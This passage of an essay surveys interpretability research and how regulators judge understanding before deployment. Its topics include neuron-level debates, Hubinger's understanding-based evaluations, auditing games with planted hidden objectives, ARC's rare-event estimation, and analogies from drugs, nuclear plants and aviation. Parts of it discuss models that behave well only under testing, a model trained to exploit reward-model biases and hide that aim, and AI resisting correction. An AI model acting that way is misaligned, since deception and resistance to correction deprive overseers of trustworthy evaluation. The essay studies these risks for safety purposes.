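Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and three colleagues found that similar networks trained on the same task can learn another method. These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and read the answer from that. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives almost no information. Its distance from the centre, on a circle of radius 1, is

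|cos(πk(a − b)/113)|

At speed 1, this is only 0.014 for numbers that are 56 apart, so the network has to rely on its other speeds for such sums. Someone who knows the method can therefore predict where the network is weakest at each speed, just as a chess player can exploit a program they know looks only three moves ahead. This supports Zakai's view, although Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two methods are versions of one more general algorithm. Even the answer to which algorithm a network uses depends on the level of description.

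Researchers can partly explain why training produced a general method. The training procedure penalised large weights, and adding by angles takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. But this doesn't explain why the network uses those five speeds, which change when training begins from a different random start.

### Whether each neuron has one job

Language models are millions of times larger than Nanda's network, and researchers first hoped to understand them neuron by neuron. They soon found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together.

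Researchers therefore trained additional programs to separate combinations of neurons into "features", each meant to represent one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how excitement over early results in 2023 faded. Different teams found different features in the same network, and a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text.

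In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to propose superposition. He now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects V-shapes. It also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In his account, other neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things too. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

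Cammarata gives figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. That result depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is only about 4 percentage points either way. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda objected that the definition was too loose and that several of the examples still seemed to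 have unrelated meanings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, since they are not directly comparable.

Two later studies broadly support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. There are exceptions even among the neat examples, such as a neuron that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes.

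The other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. In one model, for example, one neuron responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the output towards "John". Part of the disagreement about how many neurons have a single job is therefore about whether to judge a neuron by what it responds to or by what it adds to the output.

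### From neurons to whole behaviours

Researchers can interpret a high percentage of a network's neurons without understanding the same percentage of its behaviour. In the network that adds, a researcher could correctly label many neurons with descriptions such as "rises and falls about every eight numbers" and still not realise that the network was adding, because the algorithm lies in how the neurons work together.

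Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts in language models. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so its storage is spread out but still interpretable. To explain one answer, a researcher has to follow many of these neurons at once.

GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and most behaviours involve far more than two neurons. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's objection that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. His example is a joke, but at Three Mile Island a stuck valve and a misleading light, each familiar to the engineers, were dangerous in combination. The neuron counts also leave out the network's attention layers, which move information from one word to another.

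Researchers have worked out how neural networks produce some whole behaviours. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". As TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes, the researchers found that "rabbit" was already active inside the network before the second line began, and that the model wrote the line to end with that word. They had expected it to pick one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end. They then tested the finding by intervening, as Woodward's theory of explanation calls for. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

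The same researchers looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its algorithm. The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the network was doing.

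One response is that researchers are studying networks at too low a level. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compares them to meteorologists who try to forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. On this view, large networks may have regularities that are easier to find at a higher level, like pressure and temperature in a gas. Cammarata, by contrast, expects the work on individual neurons to get easier as it goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. Nobody has yet explained enough of a large model to know which view is right.

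### Acting on partial understanding

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is reckless to build ever more capable AI with our current understanding of it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted and compare their developers to alchemists. They argue that training rewards only behaviour, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. In their view, an AI much more intelligent than people would eventually be able to resist correction. Developers could not safely test that situation beforehand or try again if they had misjudged it, so they argue that developers would need a mature science of how such minds work before building one.

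The network that adds is a small example of how two mechanisms can behave alike on some inputs and differently on others. The version that had memorised its sums and the version that could add were both almost perfect on the training examples, but the researchers easily told them apart by trying other sums. Soares's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that nobody can test the most dangerous situations in advance.

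Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* accepts that networks grow like plants, but compares them to steam engines, which people also used before they had a theory of them. It expresses hope that interpretability will produce the missing theory, and that developers could then directly turn down tendencies such as deception. Soares would answer that engineers could learn from boiler explosions, but humanity might not survive a comparable failure of AI.

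Nanda's view is between these. In 2025 he said he no longer expected researchers to fully understand advanced models, or interpretability alone to reliably show that a model was not deceiving people. He still thinks partial understanding is useful as one safeguard among several. Consistent with this, he found Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

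Some evidence supports his view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons they had only partly interpreted to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. And they helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it, which someone who tested only the model's answers might have missed.

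Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

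Combining partial safeguards works best if they fail independently, but the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently. A model that hides its aims from one check may also hide them from the others.

Others reply to Soares that society relies on many things it understands no better than neural networks. Scherer's comparison of AI with prescription drugs is one such argument, and human brains are an even more familiar example. Nobody can trace the circuits in a pilot's brain, but passengers trust pilots because of their training, tests and record. Researchers have better access to a neural network than to a pilot's brain, because they can read every weight, switch off any neuron and run the same situation a thousand times.

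Passengers know a great deal about pilots without understanding their neurons. Pilots need sleep, fear death and mostly make mistakes that other people recognise. Thousands have flown for decades, and if one has a strange flaw, the others probably do not share it. A new language model has a short record, and every copy has the same flaws. Its developers can inspect it far more closely than anyone can inspect a pilot, but they have much less experience to help them predict how such systems will behave in untested situations.

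## Can anyone measure how well a neural network is understood?

Developers can look closely at a language model's internals, but this helps with a safety decision only if somebody can tell how much they have learned from it. In his 2023 essay *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that assessors examine how well developers understand what sort of model they have made and why training produced it, in addition to examining how the model behaves.

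Hubinger worried mainly about deception. A model with aims that its developers did not intend might behave well only during tests, and a capable model might detect when it is being tested. Hiding an ability is harder than hiding an aim, because developers can train the model on a task, which pushes it to perform as well as it can. But training already rewards a model for acting harmless, so nothing pushes it to reveal other aims. Hubinger feared that companies would have little reason to look further if people came to treat good behaviour in tests as proof of safety.

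He wanted a standard of understanding to meet these requirements:

- It should not depend on one method. Developers could use mechanistic interpretability to show that they understand a model, but they should be free to use other methods.
- Developers who meet it should understand the model well enough to catch dangerous failures.
- It should become stricter as models become more capable.

Hubinger admitted he didn't know how anyone could prove they understood a model. He also doubted that anyone yet understood any model well enough to catch such failures. He expected the public to find the requirement reasonable, because other industries don't normally release powerful systems they don't understand. The history of aspirin suggests that this claim about other industries is overstated, although drug companies now have to run trials.

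### Predicting what a model will do

The most obvious test resembles de Jong and De Haro's what-if questions. Developers write down how a model will behave in new situations, and an examiner then runs the model to check their predictions. Developers who do well can foresee the model's behaviour in situations like those in the test.

Developers may predict a model's behaviour well without knowing anything about its internals. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, someone who always predicts that it will do nothing dangerous is right 99.99 per cent of the time. An examiner can prevent such a guess from scoring well by giving more weight to the rare cases. It is harder to guard against developers who train a second, similar model and watch what it does. Hubinger points out that they might predict the first model's behaviour well without understanding it any better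 than before.

Testers may also be unable to create the situations that matter most. In principle, a model could behave well until it reads the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Testers who can't factor the number can't produce that input, although a computer could instantly check the factors by multiplying them. A more realistic trigger would be a news report from a year after the test, which testers could imitate, but perhaps not convincingly.

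### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 as a test of explanations of a network's internals. Researchers state which internal values matter for a behaviour. They then run the network on one input, replacing the other values with values recorded on different inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should stay the same.

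According to the explanation of the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, only the positions on five circles matter. To test this, researchers could give the network 100 + 50, keep those positions, and replace its other internal values with ones recorded while it was adding other numbers. If the network still answers 37, and also gets thousands of other sums right when tested this way, the replaced values make little difference.

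An explanation can pass this test by claiming that every value in the network matters. Nothing is then replaced, so the network behaves exactly as before. Hubinger considered this the main flaw. A commenter replied that Redwood was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations, and with an adversary that looks for parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant but that change the result.

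Another weakness is that researchers may judge the result by an average. Suppose somebody had tampered with the network so that it got one of its 12,769 sums wrong. An explanation that left out the tampering would still match the network on more than 99.99 per cent of sums. Hubinger therefore wanted evidence about the worst case as well as the average over one set of inputs.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Hubinger objected that the game measures how good the investigators' tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model. A team that wins has shown that its tools can find flaws like the planted one.

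In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a game in which four teams tried to discover a language model's hidden aim. The researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score models' answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong, because it had learned that these programs gave chocolate recipes higher scores. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The result is weak evidence that the successful teams understood the model's internals, because the training data included documents describing the biases, which a team could find by searching the text.

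Later that year, Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the same task. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Their AI investigator did best with tools that used only the models' answers, although interpretability tools sometimes helped. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so investigators who do well at these games may do worse on flaws that arise by accident.

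### Explaining a failure, or undoing it

Hubinger later suggested that developers might have to explain failures after they happened. If they could say exactly why every past failure happened, they might understand enough to prevent the next one. He accepted that this would work only as long as people could recover from the failures.

Explaining a failure is much easier than foreseeing it. Many doctors had expected the drugs in the heart drug trial to save lives, but once doctors knew about the deaths, they found a plausible explanation for them. An examiner could make the test harder by asking which change would have prevented the failure, then making that change and running the model again.

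Another of Hubinger's ideas is, roughly, to have testers find a failure that the developers must then eliminate only by removing training data. The developers may not add examples of good behaviour, since these can suppress a failure without anyone knowing where it came from. If they succeed, they probably know something about what the model learned from which data.

But developers could also succeed by trial and error. Suppose the training data comes in 1,024 blocks, one of which causes the failure. Developers could leave out half the blocks, train the model again and see whether the failure remained. After ten rounds they would have found the block, but they might still not know why it caused the failure. A commenter pointed out that training one of the largest models even once takes nearly all that a developer can afford. Hubinger agreed and hoped that somebody would find a cheaper approximation.

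### The Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers can check a method of investigation by using it on something that people already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this by applying methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip with 3,510 transistors, as it ran three video games. Engineers know exactly how the chip's parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them, work together.

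Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and noted which games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game because they did a tiny job, such as helping to add two digits, that only that game happened to need at that point. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors also closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct connection with brightness. Other methods found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but nobody could have worked out from the results how the chip processes information.

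Someone with the full list of results could correctly say whether Donkey Kong would start without a given transistor. They would pass a prediction test made of such questions despite badly misunderstanding the chip.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, because researchers can intervene in a network more precisely than Jonas and Kording did in the chip. But they can check their methods in the same way, by trying them on a system whose workings are already known. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published Tracr, a program that turns a known algorithm into the weights of a network, so they know in advance what a method should find. Trained networks are less tidy, so a method that works on Tracr's networks may still fail on them.

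### How short a proof can be

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks, each with 8,320 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

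The researchers worked out the algorithm by examining the weights. The network gives each of the four numbers a share of its "attention", then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 7, 12, 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 31.

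They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for a network. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic a computer has to do to check it. The table gives averages for three of these kinds.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 141 trillion | 99.9 per cent | 1.1 billion |
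| Part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3 per cent | 16,000 |
| All of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 per cent | 8,000 |

The longest proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The middle proof relies on how the network averages the numbers it attends to. If neither 5 nor 17 alone can draw the network's attention away from a 40, a mixture of the two can't either. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

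The shortest proof also uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. This finding is only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for the most harm that anything left out of the explanation could do to the model's performance. The guarantee therefore drops to 70.2 per cent.

"Unexplained dimensions" are the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour in full. Without any explanation, there are about 1.1 billion of them, one score for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16.8 million inputs.

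A good explanation allows a proof that is short and has a high guarantee. The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the longest one, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across networks, and found higher guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

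This measure comes closer than most to what Hubinger wanted. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use it to judge explanations from any source, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. It can't always rank two explanations, though, since one may allow a shorter proof and the other a higher guarantee. It also doesn't require a person to understand anything, because a computer might find a short proof that nobody can follow. The theorem also has to state exactly what the network should do, which is easy for "choose the largest number" but much harder for "do not deceive the user".

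Small errors are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If 100 parts of a calculation are each off by 1, randomly too high or too low, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 10. A proof has to allow for an error of 100 unless it can rule out that all the errors go in the same direction. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of their network at once, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with reasonable guesses about the unexplained parts.

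### Doing better than random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on proofs, bases its own measure on such guesses. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation of a network should let a computer estimate the network's behaviour at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computing.

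Random sampling is a demanding standard for common events but a weak one for rare events. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N random runs typically has a relative error of

r = √((1 − p) / (pN))

so the number of runs needed for a given error is

N = (1 − p) / (pr²)

To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 10 per cent, testers need about 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or 100 million, runs. The event would happen about 100 times in those runs, give or take 10. If it never happened in 3 million runs, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its probability at one in a million, but testers couldn't tell whether the true probability was close to that or a thousand times lower.

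ARC gives an example of how an explanation could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately. With 100 million runs for each, they could estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within about 17 per cent.

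This works only if the conditions are independent. If the other two each held 1% of the time when the first did, the chance of a catastrophe could be 10⁻¹⁰, or 100 million times higher. People can easily assume independence where there is none, as with Knight and Leveson's programs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, for every kind of network, some "mechanistic" method can at least match sampling, given an explanation not much longer than the network itself. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule that such a method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which makes about a million combinations, and outputs 1 on all 100 that somebody tries. Sampling would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic method whose explanation implied an average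 of 0 would correct only for the 100 tested cases and estimate about 0.0001. It could estimate 1 only if the explanation gave a reason why the other outputs should be 1 too. A model that behaves well only on the inputs people happen to test should therefore be less likely to mislead such a method.

Someone could still cheat by putting the answer in the explanation. ARC addresses this by choosing the question at random from a set so large that a short explanation can't include every answer. In the same way, an examiner can ask a crane driver questions chosen at random from a set too large for a memorised chart to cover.

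The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network. A computer would use it to calculate the estimate, and perhaps nobody at the company would understand the model any better. Hubinger wanted to assess what developers understand, so this measure may not suit his purpose. But a reliable number might satisfy a regulator who wants to know the chance of a catastrophe. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

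### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has so far beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used networks with random weights and 256 neurons in each layer. Their method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to get within 1 per cent of this figure. The method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their outputs depart from a bell curve.

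For the same amount of arithmetic, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect it to outperform sampling again if the layers are wide enough.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. Sampling would need more than 6 million runs to be as accurate.

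In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these results by any method. In the first main phase, on networks 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, though ARC had strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and half as deep, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, reports that the gain from one of ARC's more detailed methods fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, because small errors build up from layer to layer.

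Trained networks are even harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that making good estimates from their weights is challenging "even for tiny models". ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a set of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC published to encourage research on this problem. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, according to 4o4 AI's summary of that work, also titled *AlgZoo*.

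| Networks | Weights in each | Trained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest that ARC more or less fully understands | 32 | Yes | Nearly full explanation |
| Networks that pick the largest of four numbers | 8,320 | Yes | Proofs of accuracy |
| ARC's networks with four hidden layers | About 330,000 | No | Estimates better than sampling |
| First main phase of the contest | 2.1 million | No | Variations of sampling did best |

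All of these are tiny compared with a large language model. Many researchers would say they understand the clock-arithmetic network, which has far more than 32 weights. ARC's standard is much stricter, because it requires an explanation to account for how often the network is right as well as the algorithm it uses.

Researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in language models, but with methods that need less understanding. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small models. One searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having searched. The other extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Both worked better than plain sampling, and searching worked better than extrapolating.

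*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers estimates for outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. For the rarest of these, plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ runs for 10 per cent accuracy. One method of extrapolation splits the internal values from each run into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then combines parts from different runs, so it can make 100 million combinations from 10,000 runs. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts depend on each other in ways the method does not remove.

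To apply its approach to a large model, ARC would also need a mathematical description of the inputs users will send and an exact definition of a catastrophe. It would probably also have to follow the model's training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, an examiner with only the finished model could not find it. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training creates it, which would require the developer's cooperation from the start.

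### Systems that people can only run

All these measures assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something simpler to know about a network than the result of running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. Astronomers can calculate where Venus will be in a hundred years without following it day by day, but some very simple computer programs seem to allow no such shortcut. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

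Turing's proof does not rule out shortcuts for particular programs, and researchers have already found one for the network that adds. ARC's conjecture also allows for behaviour without any pattern. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but only ten affect its output, and its answers to the 1,024 combinations of those ten look random. Even with an explanation that identifies the ten inputs, somebody has to run the network 1,024 times to find its exact average output, but running it on every combination of all 100 inputs would take about 10³⁰ runs. So even if parts of a network are irreducible, understanding the rest can save a great deal of work.

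Nobody knows how much of a large model has a simpler description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is bold. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

Higher-level regularities, like the pressure of steam in a boiler, may be enough to predict how a model usually behaves. They are less helpful for predicting rare catastrophes. A boiler bursts at its weakest rivet, so an engineer who knows only the average strength of the rivets can't predict when it will burst.

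## How much understanding do engineers and regulators demand before use?

Regulators were deciding how much understanding to require long before anyone tried to measure how well people understand neural networks. Their standards differ between industries, and sometimes within one. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require a drug company to know how its medicine works, but encourages it to know exactly how its mixing machines affect the pills.

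### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug if the company shows that it works and is safe enough. The company doesn't have to know the drug's mechanism, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a 2021 review. Metformin, for example, is approved for type 2 diabetes although its mechanism is still unclear. A company that knows a drug's mechanism well can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of its trials.

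The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) explains that a drug's label must summarise how the drug works at whatever levels are known, from the cell to the whole body. If nobody knows how the drug produces the desired effect, the drug company must state this on the label and must not offer untested theories instead. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, contains a similar rule for older drugs.

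Estimates of the share of approved drugs without a known mechanism range from about 1 to 18 per cent, mainly because researchers define "known" differently. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) covers new drugs approved between 2013 and 2023. It lists the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8 per cent) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency's 424 (3 per cent). Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs that aren't fully understood. But 32 of the 49 were among the 185 drugs that only the FDA approved. Among the FDA's other 398 drugs, the share was 4 per cent. Companies don't always apply to both agencies, and some drugs reach European patients through national regulators, so the gap may have little to do with how strict either agency is about mechanisms.

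The lowest estimate of the share of approved drugs with no known target, meaning the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, is about 1 per cent. It comes from Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*. Earlier researchers had put the share at 7 per cent and reported that up to 18 per cent of approved drugs had no well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues started with 1,382 approved drugs in a database, which listed no target for 127 of them. They set aside 49, including diagnostic agents and drugs applied to the skin. For the other 78, they used a program to compare each drug's structure with molecules known to act on more than 2,500 targets. They used the results to search the scientific literature and found that other scientists had already identified most of the targets. That left 13 drugs with no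 known target.

Even that search could not count every drug whose accepted explanation is wrong. The database listed two kinds of target for benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but it had hardly any effect on either when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it. A drug's target is also only the first step in its mechanism. Scientists knew flecainide's target, but heart doctors were still wrong about whether the drug would save lives.

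The FDA asks for more understanding when human trials can provide less evidence. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to test an antidote, so the FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that a company may use animal studies to show that such a drug works, but only if scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it. The company still has to show in people that the drug is safe.

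In February 2026 the agency proposed something similar for gene therapies designed for very few patients, sometimes only one. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is a draft and has no legal force. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that a developer would have to identify a specific abnormality, show that it is clearly connected to the disease, and design a therapy that acts on it directly. The law firm AGG's *New Frontier* points out that developers would still need substantial evidence that the therapy works, such as signs that it reached its target and comparisons with how the disease normally progresses. That caution is reasonable, because a therapy that corrects a faulty gene may also have other effects, even if the chain from the gene to the disease is as short as the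 one in Howick's goitre example.

### A "well understood" factory

The FDA has also defined what it means to understand a manufacturing process. Under the FDA's *PAT* (2004), which is about process analytical technology, a process is generally well understood when:

- the company has identified and explained all critical sources of variability
- the process manages that variability
- the company can accurately and reliably predict the product's quality across the whole range of materials and conditions it has set for the process.

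Many manufacturers blend a powder for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and then test samples in a laboratory. A fixed time can fail when a new delivery has larger grains, because the usual specifications for raw materials cover only chemical identity and purity. A company that understood how grain size affects mixing could measure the powder during blending and stop when the mixture was even.

An inspector could check the third condition by choosing settings within the range and comparing the predictions with the results. The first condition is much harder to check because nobody can show that they have found *all* the critical sources. The FDA adds that a good production record may not be enough to show understanding. A factory at stage five of Bohn's scale could have an excellent record, but the FDA's definition requires something closer to stage six or seven.

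Companies don't have to meet this definition. The FDA hoped they would want to, because they could then release batches based on measurements taken during production and would have more ways to justify new monitoring equipment. It blamed the industry's reluctance to innovate partly on uncertainty about how regulators would react.

### Nuclear power stations and airliners

Nobody can run thousands of trials of a reactor meltdown, and British nuclear regulation depends heavily on explanation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* guide its inspectors in judging an operator's safety case. One fundamental principle requires the operator to demonstrate an effective understanding of the hazards and of how the plant controls them. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, says the original purpose of a safety case was to demonstrate and communicate that understanding.

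The principles let operators use tests and experience, and don't require a derivation from the laws of physics. Operators must also show that their models represent the plant adequately and check how much the results change when the assumptions change. For safety systems that rely on software, inspectors look for high standards throughout development and independent checks of the finished product. The operator must also keep enough in-house expertise to understand the safety case, even if a contractor wrote it.

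Software engineers in aviation have to account for their programs in more detail. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airliner software, developers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code with no stated purpose.

For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the result on its own. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground, the engines are idling and the pilot has pulled a lever. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold, and in each of the others, exactly one fails. If the program required ten conditions instead of three, there would be 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests would be enough.

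Meeting the standard gives developers a documented mechanistic understanding of their program, but it doesn't entitle them to claim any particular failure rate. This fits Butler and Finelli's conclusion that testing couldn't confirm one.

These methods don't work on a neural network. In the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, none of the 227,000 weights corresponds to a written requirement. The program that runs the network does the same few kinds of arithmetic for every sum, so a single test could run every line of code and show almost nothing about whether the network gets other sums right.

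The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed a different approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers would define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, and provide evidence that the system performs well on data it hasn't seen. For a camera that helps pilots find a runway, they would need enough pictures taken in rain, at dusk and with snow on the ground. Developers would also have to give engineers and pilots explanations suited to their work.

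EASA accepted that developers may not always be able to understand a neural network's inner workings well enough. Developers would then have to limit the danger in another way, such as by having a conventional system monitor the network. EASA's paper covered systems that assist or work with people and left more independent systems for later.

### What practitioners mean by understanding

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes what engineers themselves expect. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects and doesn't call himself an expert.

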